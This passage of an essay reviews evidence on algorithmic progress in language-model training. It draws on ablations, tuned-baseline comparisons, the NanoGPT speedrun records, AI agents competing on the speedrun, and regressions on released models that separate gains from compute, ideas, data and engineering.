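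The 3,360× estimate is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from released models. The difference could come from data, tokenizers, many small changes or an error in the exponents.

### Data, post-training and speed

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They estimated the gain from better data sets at no more than 3× and left it out of their total because it was too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured this gain directly. They took one public model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model on every pairing of recipe and data set. Since losses on different data sets aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from the oldest to the newest was 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes.

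If this held at larger scales, the biggest contribution since 2019 would be data engineering. The 3.7× isn't purely a gain from ideas either, because the recipes include initialization, schedules and other settings. But the experiment leaves out synthetic data and, because it starts with GPT-2, the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of gain hardly interact, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures fit this less well. Changing both from old to new gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in six years, whereas independent gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would multiply to about 44×.

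Better data may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. It also cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models instead rose with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰. Replacing the constant 2× with 7× would raise the 3,360× to nearly 12,000×, almost all of it from scale-dependent changes.

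The experiments also don't cover post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably scale-dependent, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of reinforcement learning varies with compute.

Counting FLOP also leaves out differences in speed. It misses the gains from faster kernels and part of the Transformer's own advantage, because a large LSTM, like other recurrent networks, would use modern chips poorly and might take far too long to train. The 352× figure covers only the arithmetic the LSTM would need.

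### A second estimate

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated gains for seven well-known methods, mostly from the original papers. Their estimate for the Transformer is 20–50×, fairly close to the roughly 77× that Gundlach and colleagues get at 2017 levels of compute. But the lower estimate relies on the estimated FLOP figures in the 2017 Transformer paper, which reflect both the method and the code. The 50× figure also compares a single Transformer with an ensemble, a group of models whose compute is added together.

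In training runs of GPT-2 versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, FlashAttention, a faster attention kernel, had almost no effect on the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. But it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model (a 1.27× speedup) and from 484 minutes to 320 for the larger one (1.51×).

Sanderson and colleagues call layer normalization and rotary encoding "compute-independent", but their own results fit this poorly. Together with FlashAttention, the two produced a gain of 3.48× in the smaller model and only 1.80× in the larger. Two other changes, sparse attention and multi-query attention, seemed to hurt the smaller model and make little difference to the larger, which Sanderson and colleagues take as evidence that such methods need scale. But both changes gave the larger model a lower loss than the baseline, so the paper's formula should give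 gains of at least 1, not the reported 0.96 and 0.93. Two model sizes are also too few to establish whether the gains depend on scale.

### Whether published ideas work elsewhere

Gundlach and Sanderson both tested changes that the field had already adopted, but most proposed changes are never adopted. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 proposed changes, all implemented in one codebase, with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. It measured pre-training loss, performance on three tasks after further training, and performance on translation.

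Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were either small, such as a new activation function, or made the model slower or gave it more parameters. Several other helpful changes, including mixture-of-experts layers, had been developed by their inventors in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspected that gains depend heavily on implementation details. To check for mistakes in their own code, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

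"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" kept the training settings fixed across designs, which favors a baseline that already has good ones. It also tested 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the configuration tried first, and the best still had a higher loss than the standard model (2.265 against 2.182). This is some evidence that poor tuning wasn't the whole problem, but the check covered only one design.

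Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to see how much scores vary by chance. Six changes beat it on a set of 12 benchmarks by more than twice that variation, but only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. One, Softpick, improved accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The other, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

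The paper's title is a little too pessimistic. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline of that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, and a run that scored low by chance would make all seven changes look better than they are.

One of their failed changes, replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points. Gundlach and Sanderson measured only loss, so they could have missed changes that greatly lower or raise benchmark accuracy but have little effect on loss.

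The two replications make it hard to give an idea a fixed value. The gain published for an idea also depends on the code, settings and model size its inventors used, and for most ideas it mostly disappears when those change. The Transformer is unusual because its advantage persisted across so many reimplementations.

### Large ideas or large compute

The ablations support two conclusions. First, a few large changes, above all the Transformer, produced most of the gain in pre-training efficiency, while dozens of smaller ones added little. Second, those changes were large because compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress they reviewed amounts to about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years. Using figures from the first version of their paper, Forethought puts the progress at 21,400× with the actual growth in compute and 155×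 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Both conclusions follow from the same curves. The Transformer and the extra compute would each have produced a much smaller improvement without the other, so no ablation can determine how much of the combined gain is due to each.

The second conclusion gives engineering a larger role, because engineers had to make those budgets usable. Patel and Han think much of the work on models was also valuable mainly because it helped make them usable, since large runs tend to break as gradients explode or memory runs out. The ablations can't test this claim. The largest models in Gundlach's experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs, so they needed almost none of the engineering that a frontier run depends on.

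## Experiments with better-tuned baselines and public speed records

Researchers can also test a new idea by tuning and implementing the older method as well as they can, rather than by removing the idea from the newer one. If the older method then performs as well as the newer one, the improvement credited to the idea came from tuning or better code.

This mistake is easy to make. People who invent a method spend months on it and often leave the method they compare it with, the baseline, on default settings. If C is the compute a method needs to reach a given loss, the gain they report is

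C(old, untuned) / C(new, tuned) = [C(old, untuned) / C(old, tuned)] × [C(old, tuned) / C(new, tuned)]

Suppose tuning would make the old method 1.5 times as efficient, and the new method is 1.1 times as efficient as the tuned old one. The published gain over the untuned old method is then 1.65×. Most of that gain comes from tuning, and the new idea contributes only the factor of 1.1.

### Old methods with better settings

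*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, found that a well-tuned LSTM could beat the published scores of newer recurrent networks. They used an automatic search to tune the LSTM and some newer designs in the same way. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, an LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better). The published scores were 65.4 for a recurrent highway network, a newer design of about the same size, and 62.4 for a network more than twice as large, which another team had designed by automated search.

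*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO. PPO's main idea is a simpler way to stop any one update from changing the system's behavior too much. But its usual code also included nine little-noticed details, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without these details and concluded that they produced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

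In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) applied a modern training recipe to ResNet-50, a computer vision network from 2015. With the same architecture, it classified 80.4% of test images correctly, compared with about 76% under the standard recipe. Not all of this gain came from engineering, because the new recipe trained for much longer and included newer ideas such as blending pairs of training images.

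Optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters, are the best-studied case for language models. The usual choice is Adam or its variant AdamW. In 2019 the inventors of LAMB, another optimizer, reported that it beat Adam when each update used 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) repeated the test on BERT, an early language model, with a better-tuned Adam. At 32,768 examples per update, Adam reached a loss of 1.277, better than LAMB's 1.342. Two differences in the code probably also contributed to Adam's lower loss.

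Wen and Hall (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning each optimizer separately on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Inventors of new optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW. In Wen and Hall's tests, the fastest optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. They also found that comparisons in the middle of a run can mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse when the learning rate falls near the end.

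Comparing optimizers fairly takes a lot of work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should get right, including the learning rate, warmup, weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) and batch size. It recommends similar tuning budgets for all the optimizers. Poor tuning can also favor the old method, since a new optimizer may do badly with settings chosen for AdamW.

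Reinforcement learning for language models has had a similar problem. In a 2025 analysis, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several prominent papers had reported scores for their starting models well below those other people had measured for the same models. Part of the apparent gain from training therefore came from underestimating the starting models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated many methods under the same conditions and found that most of the reinforcement learning gains were modest. One popular test, the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. *JustRL* (2025) trained two small models with one simple recipe and fixed settings, and matched or beat more elaborate methods with about half the compute.

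These studies still leave room for new ideas to matter. The fastest optimizers in Wen and Hall's comparison, including Muon and SOAP, share the idea of treating each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. AdamW rescales each entry of the update separately. Muon replaces the whole update matrix, G = USVᵀ, with roughly UVᵀ, so that the update has about the same strength in every direction.

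Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead starts with a rescaled copy of G and repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The constants are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The step consists of matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs, and it works with 16-bit numbers. So Muon still helped when compared with fairly tuned baselines, but it also needed an efficient way to run. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, later used a version of Muon.

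### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon became known through a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenged people to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The baseline was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Contestants publish their code and build on earlier entries, so the list of records shows which changes made training faster.

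The time fell to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, with Muon, to 2.93 minutes in January 2025, and to 81.2 seconds by May 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records, down to Brunborg's own 6.7 seconds in October 2026, about 1/400 of the starting time.

Each record can be written as a speedup factor, and multiplying the factors for each kind of change shows where the speed came from. Muon's first record, for example, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. The table below groups the records by their one-line descriptions. A record counts toward a group only if everything in its description belongs there, and otherwise it counts as mixed. Changes to the network or the optimizer's method count as ideas, even small ones like dropping a layer. The table has two columns because Jordan retimed the January 2025 record under new rules and newer software,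 which changed its time from 176 to 180.8 seconds.

| Group | 45 min to 2.93 min | 180.8 s to 67.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 2.50× | 1.39× |
| Kernels, number formats, communication, software versions | 1.33× | 1.30× |
| Tuning | 1.07× | 1.06× |
| Data | none | none |
| Mixed | 4.30× | 1.40× |
| All records | 15.3× | 2.68× |

On a logarithmic scale, ideas alone account for 34% of the gain in each period. Kernels, software and tuning together account for 13% in the first period and 33% in the second. The rest comes from records that mix ideas with these other changes. Counting every mixed record as an idea would raise the share of ideas to 87% in the first period and 67% in the second.

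The range is wide because several of the biggest early records combined different kinds of work. One, worth a factor of 1.43, came from tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings. Another, also worth 1.43, came from switching to a new attention library and changing the attention pattern. Counting just the second record as kernel work would raise the kernel factor for the first period from 1.33 to 1.91.

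Other people's counts are similar. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough estimates of the time each saved. The ten changes classed as machine learning add up to 19 seconds and the six classed as engineering add up to 9, so engineering again accounts for about a third of the time saved. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had the AI model Claude assign each record to one category, and architecture was the largest.

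The zeros for data result from the rules, which don't let contestants change the stream of training tokens. In January 2025, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but the run didn't count because it used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the new tokenizer nearly halved the vocabulary, which saved a lot of arithmetic.

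### The last two records

The table stops at 67.6 seconds because the next record, 39.9 seconds, combined at least six changes. They included a new set of optimizers, 8-bit arithmetic, fewer layers, and recording a whole training step so that the GPU can replay it with less waiting. Nobody can tell from the description alone how much each change contributed to the 1.69× speedup.

Brunborg's record then cut the time by a factor of 5.95, more than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

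This is clearly an idea, and it came after nearly a hundred records, most of them small. But it is hard to separate from data and engineering. The table covers 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the January 2025 record trained on, so the model can look up far more text than it has time to learn from. The loss on some famous passages, including parts of *Moby-Dick*, fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, though most of the gain came from ordinary phrases. Building such a table within a few seconds also takes serious engineering.

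It is less clear how much the hints help outside the contest. A lookup table lowers the loss on text that repeats, but it may do much less for reasoning or writing code, which the speedrun doesn't test.

### How order and overlap change the sums

Each change's share of the improvement depends on whether it is measured by time saved or by speedup factor. Muon's first record saved 6.5 minutes and the hints saved 33 seconds, so Muon looks about 12 times as important by time saved. By speedup factor, the hints are far ahead, at 5.95 against Muon's 1.26. Speedup factors are better for estimating how much an improvement would save on another run, but they still depend on when each change arrived.

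The contestants have even gained speed by undoing earlier changes. In November 2024, one record cut training time by 10% by using separate parameters for reading tokens and predicting them, instead of sharing the same ones. More than a year later, going back to shared parameters, together with some retuning, cut the time by another 2.5%. Two changes after that, contestants shared the parameters for the first two-thirds of training and then separated them. Each choice apparently suited the model at the time, so the benefit of sharing parameters depends on the rest of the model.

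Some gains also depend on two records. Two weeks after Muon appeared, Jordan spread its extra arithmetic over the eight GPUs, which cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. The table lists this gain as engineering, but without Muon there would have been no extra arithmetic to spread. If both changes had come in one record, the table would have listed that record as mixed.

flukeskywalker, in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, rearranges the ingredients partly for this reason. The project aims to build stronger plain baselines, since the official sequence mixes everything from software upgrades to network design.

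### Why a tuned baseline is hard to beat

The log includes only the successes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the work behind one small record. Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen directions in optimizers, attention, schedules and architecture, and most made things worse. About a third of the ideas failed in their first test run.

Some of the failures were due to engineering. Training on shorter sequences at first should have saved about three seconds, and each step did get faster. But the software had to recompile the model every time the length changed, and this took more time than the shorter sequences saved. Several new optimizers failed because they average over so many steps that they need more than 1,500 to warm up, and the whole run had about 1,450. They might help in a longer run.

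The change that worked came from a published method called exclusive self-attention, which removes the part of attention's output that a token already had. In its published form, the method reached a loss of 3.2816, missing the target of under 3.28. The students then applied it to more layers and let each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) learn how much to remove. This lowered the loss enough to cut 30 steps from the schedule and still meet the target. The official time fell from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds.

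djdumpling draws a useful conclusion from this. A replacement has to beat a part that skilled people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to beat nothing. That makes the speedrun a much tougher test than a comparison with default settings. It also means that a good idea can fail there because nobody has yet spent months tuning it.

Differences this small are close to the noise. Four records in 2025 turned out to have a loss of about 3.281, just above the target. These records changed only the systems code, so the rules had not required a statistical test. *Modded-NanoGPT* attributes the excess loss to a change Jordan made to number-format constants during retiming, and keeps the records because the fix would be easy.

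### FLOP and seconds

Since the contest measures time, its results should reflect faster kernels, which FLOP counts miss. Gundlach estimated the FLOP used by each record, with help from AI models, and compared the estimates with the record times. Nearly all the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else, including better utilization and lower-precision number formats, added only about 1.1×.

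This is hard to reconcile with the table, where kernels and software multiply to 1.73× over the two periods. The FLOP figures are rough, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that many of the ideas slowed the hardware down. Muon saved steps but made each one slower until Jordan distributed the work. If the engineers were mostly recovering speed lost to new components, their work would add little to the net figure, even though the records would have been slower without it.

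The speed records started from Karpathy's 2024 code, which already had FlashAttention and fused kernels, which do several operations in one pass, so the records leave out earlier gains. To estimate those gains, Gundlach compared the largest GPT-2, which cost roughly $50,000 to train in 2019, with Karpathy's 2024 copy, which cost $672. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and the copy used about a third of the FLOP. Those two changes would have cut the cost to around $1,670. That leaves a factor of about 2.5 for better utilization and similar gains, close to Gundlach's 2.25. The inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the true gain may be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

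### From GPT-2 to nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat, a small, complete training system, includes many improvements from the speedrun. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's chips running for a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). By January 2026, he could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using eight H100s for 3.04 hours. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years.

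Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how this might break down:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimizers
- 2.5× from optimizations for particular hardware, such as kernels and number formats
- 8× from better data

Excluding hardware, the total is 100×. On a logarithmic scale, learning algorithms account for 35% of that, optimizations for 20% and data for 45%. If data work counts as engineering, engineering contributed nearly two-thirds.

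Byrnes chose the numbers to check that a broader argument was plausible, didn't examine them in detail, and has no experience training language models. Gundlach's figure of about 10× for hardware would leave 60× for everything else instead of 100×. The data figure is also uncertain. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat from carefully selected educational pages, which may simply be closer to what the 22 tests cover.

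Part of the data gain may also come from using text better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten or more times, while newer models are mostly trained on each page once. Gundlach thinks that better text of the same quantity gave a gain of about 2–4×, and that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently if it had known how much text to use and had repeated it less. The gain from using text better still counts as engineering by the definitions used here, but cleaning data alone would not have produced it.

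The gain from optimizations is also disputed. In the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes allowed up to 20× for them. A commenter replied that the utilization of large training runs had varied by less than 2× in six years. In the revised post, Byrnes accepts that utilization has barely risen, but points out that engineers have had to work hard to keep it from falling as chips got faster and clusters grew. Byrnes also argues that the gains from optimizations can't grow exponentially for long, because utilization has a ceiling and a number takes at least one bit.

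### A network from 1989

Karpathy did a similar exercise with a much older system in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

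Karpathy then kept the old data and added methods from the intervening years, including a different loss function, the AdamW optimizer, ReLU (a simpler activation function), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and small shifts of the images. Together, these methods cut errors on the test images by about 60%. More data reduced the errors further.

Most of these changes are ideas, so this case is stronger evidence for ideas than nanochat is. They also needed more training, which would have been painfully slow in 1989, when a single run took three days. Karpathy could try dozens of variations in an afternoon, while LeCun's team could try very few. So faster computers and code also make it easier to find out which ideas work.

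### AI agents on the same tasks

Contests like these suit AI agents because a program can score every attempt. The company Prime Intellect used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, so only the optimizer matters and faster kernels don't help. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting up to eight days on eight GPUs. In the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting code and the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 53.6%.

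In a separate project with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at searching for settings and combining known methods. They had trouble inventing new methods and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. This fits the distinction between tuning and ideas fairly well, though newer models have come out since.

Agents have also set full speed records. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* also reports that, on nanochat, the system reached the same loss as the previous best 1.3 times as fast. This gain from more searching suggests that even popular, heavily tuned code can still be made somewhat faster.

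### What eight GPUs can't show

Speedrun improvements carry over to somewhat larger models. A second track of the contest uses a model with 350 million parameters. In January 2025 Jordan simply scaled up the small model's code, and the training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, an 11.9× speedup. The small model's speedup was 15.0× by then. An earlier version of the code, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 on one test for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5× gain. The small model's gain at that point was about 3.5×.

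The gains shrink in both cases, as the optimizer speedups did in Wen and Hall's study. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a limit on how confident its predictions can be. Because the model size is fixed, the contest could also miss changes that help little at 124 million parameters but a lot at a trillion. Gundlach and colleagues found that changes of this kind account for most of the progress in pre-training efficiency.

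A contest with a model this small probably undercounts engineering the most. The model fits on one GPU, the eight GPUs sit in a single machine, and a run ends before hardware is likely to fail. In 2025, compiling the code for the first time took about seven minutes, several times as long as the record run, but the official time excluded it. So the contest can't measure engineering that makes larger models possible, and Gundlach describes much of the work on kernels and parallel training that way.

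## Statistical studies of released models

Statistical studies cover the large models that speed records leave out. Researchers collect the training compute, test scores and release dates of many released models, then fit an equation that predicts a model's score from its compute. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, researchers count the difference as progress in methods.

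This approach has the advantage of using real models, some of them very large. But progress here means whatever compute doesn't explain, including any errors in the compute figures.

### A regression on 809 models

The most detailed recent study is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They calculated compute from each model's parameters and training tokens and fitted this equation:

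ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which allows for the fact that points are harder to gain near 100%.
- β₀ is a constant.
- β log₁₀(c) is the effect of training compute, c. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.
- δ is the same for all models released in the same period, and stands for progress that the whole field shares. There are three periods, each lasting nine months to a year.
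- ν is the same for all models from one developer, and stands for its "secret sauce".
- ε is what remains, and belongs to the individual model.

Any of the last three terms can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. For shared progress, the formula is

M = 10^(δ/β)

The estimate of δ for the last period is 0.692, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)) to match a typical model of late 2024.

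The differences between developers are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also differed greatly. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Between the two, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, meaning that GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and developer would predict.

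Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this drop.

### How firm these numbers are

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure is an outside estimate. If the true value were a tenth as large, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model effect would increase by the same amount. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates. The best model was then DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The two models' scores differ by about 1.8, of which compute contributed 1.5. Compute therefore still dominates, though this comparison covers a much smaller increase in compute.

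The figure for shared progress is less secure because it is a ratio of two estimates, δ and β, which both change with the sample. Applying the same formula to the paper's other regressions gives 2.2× for the 122 models from major developers, 1.7× for the smaller half of those models and 51× for the larger half. The whole 7.5× gain also came between the first and second periods. The estimate of δ was 0.702 in the second period and 0.692 in the third, so the regression shows no shared progress during the last year or so.

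The estimated developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most at the frontier, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because these companies disclose little about their models.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute this used. When these models were included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The sample also ends in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out. The 80–90% figure therefore describes a period when companies improved their models mainly through bigger pre-training runs.

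### Engineering is in every term

None of the regression's terms separates ideas from engineering. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality data, teacher models and "engineering excellence" as possible sources of the developer effect. A secret architecture would show up in that effect in the same way as a very good data team. Much of Microsoft's factor of 60 probably comes from data, since its Phi models are Epoch AI's example of how far synthetic data can improve efficiency.

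The model effect also combines several factors. Teams at one company can presumably use most of the same secret ideas, so a 41-fold gap between the company's own models suggests that data, tuning and specialization matter a great deal. Some of the gap may come from training for particular tests. The gap was 186-fold on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

The regression uses only total FLOP, so the compute term includes the engineering that made large runs possible. If utilization doubled over the period, that would account for about 8% (log 2 / log 5,000) of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

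The actual rise was probably smaller, but as Byrnes pointed out, engineers also had to keep utilization from falling as clusters grew. If older software had reached only a tenth of the actual utilization on the newest clusters, compute would have grown 500-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and engineering would account for 27% of the growth. The tenth is only an illustration, and the data set has no information on utilization to replace it.

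This affects how to read the paper's main conclusion, that scale rather than proprietary technology drives the frontier. Knowing how to keep a huge training run working is itself partly proprietary technology. A company with the same chips but without that knowledge would have a smaller c, and the regression would attribute its lower score to a lack of compute.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most later work builds on Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Their equation treats progress as if it made models and data sets larger. A model with N parameters in year Y counts as having

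N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year and g is the yearly rate of progress. Training data gets a similar adjustment with its own rate. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending the trend in algorithmic efficiency from 2014 to 2023 gives the well-known total gain of about 22,000×. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" calls this extrapolation naive because no gain even half that large appears in its data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. The paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms, which here include better data.

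The study also estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2×, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's share was 72%. Much of the disagreement arises because Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so its gain hardly grows with compute (6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵). The ablations found that the gain grows quickly with compute.

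The released models don't show which assumption is right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation, and some that let the effect of scale change over time predicted new data almost as well as their preferred one. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the effect of compute had changed. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, which would make the gain from newer methods grow by about 1.6× for every tenfold increase in the older method's compute. The change was not statistically significant, but the test was too imprecise to rule it out.

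So the data are consistent with either many small ideas or a few large ones that became more valuable as compute grew. In the second case, engineers who made larger runs possible would be responsible for part of the gains attributed to algorithmic progress in the regression.

### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption is false and can bias the result. Companies test their methods in small runs before deciding how much compute to spend, so compute depends partly on how good the methods are.

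Whitfill works through the case of training data, D. If ε is the unobserved quality of a developer's methods, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where L is the loss, B is a constant and the rate of progress is β_year/β. The regression leaves out ε. If developers with better methods also use more data, it attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The bias goes the other way if better methods let a company manage with less data.

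In Whitfill's simulations, this effect made true progress of 45% a year appear as 16.5% when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Outside the simulations, experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

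The developer term in the 2026 regression partly solves this problem, because it allows some companies to be consistently better than others. It doesn't account for differences within a company. If a company uses its most promising methods in its largest training runs, which seems likely, the regression attributes some of the benefit of those methods to compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the objection differently. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated the effect of compute by comparing models only within the same Llama family, where methods and data are the same. They then used that estimate to work out how much other models had gained from better methods, and got about 6× a year. But the 6× figure depends on three families of four models each, which give 5×, 4× and 20×.

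### Estimates for a single year

A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach it has fallen. This gives some of the highest estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 each year. A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that most of this fall was due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less.

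Epoch AI's 2026 review gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

The review found that error bars on published estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the two studies above, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and acknowledges that the estimate is rough. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the difference.

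Two other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats better algorithms as a by-product of investment in compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates and gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, so its result isn't only about training.

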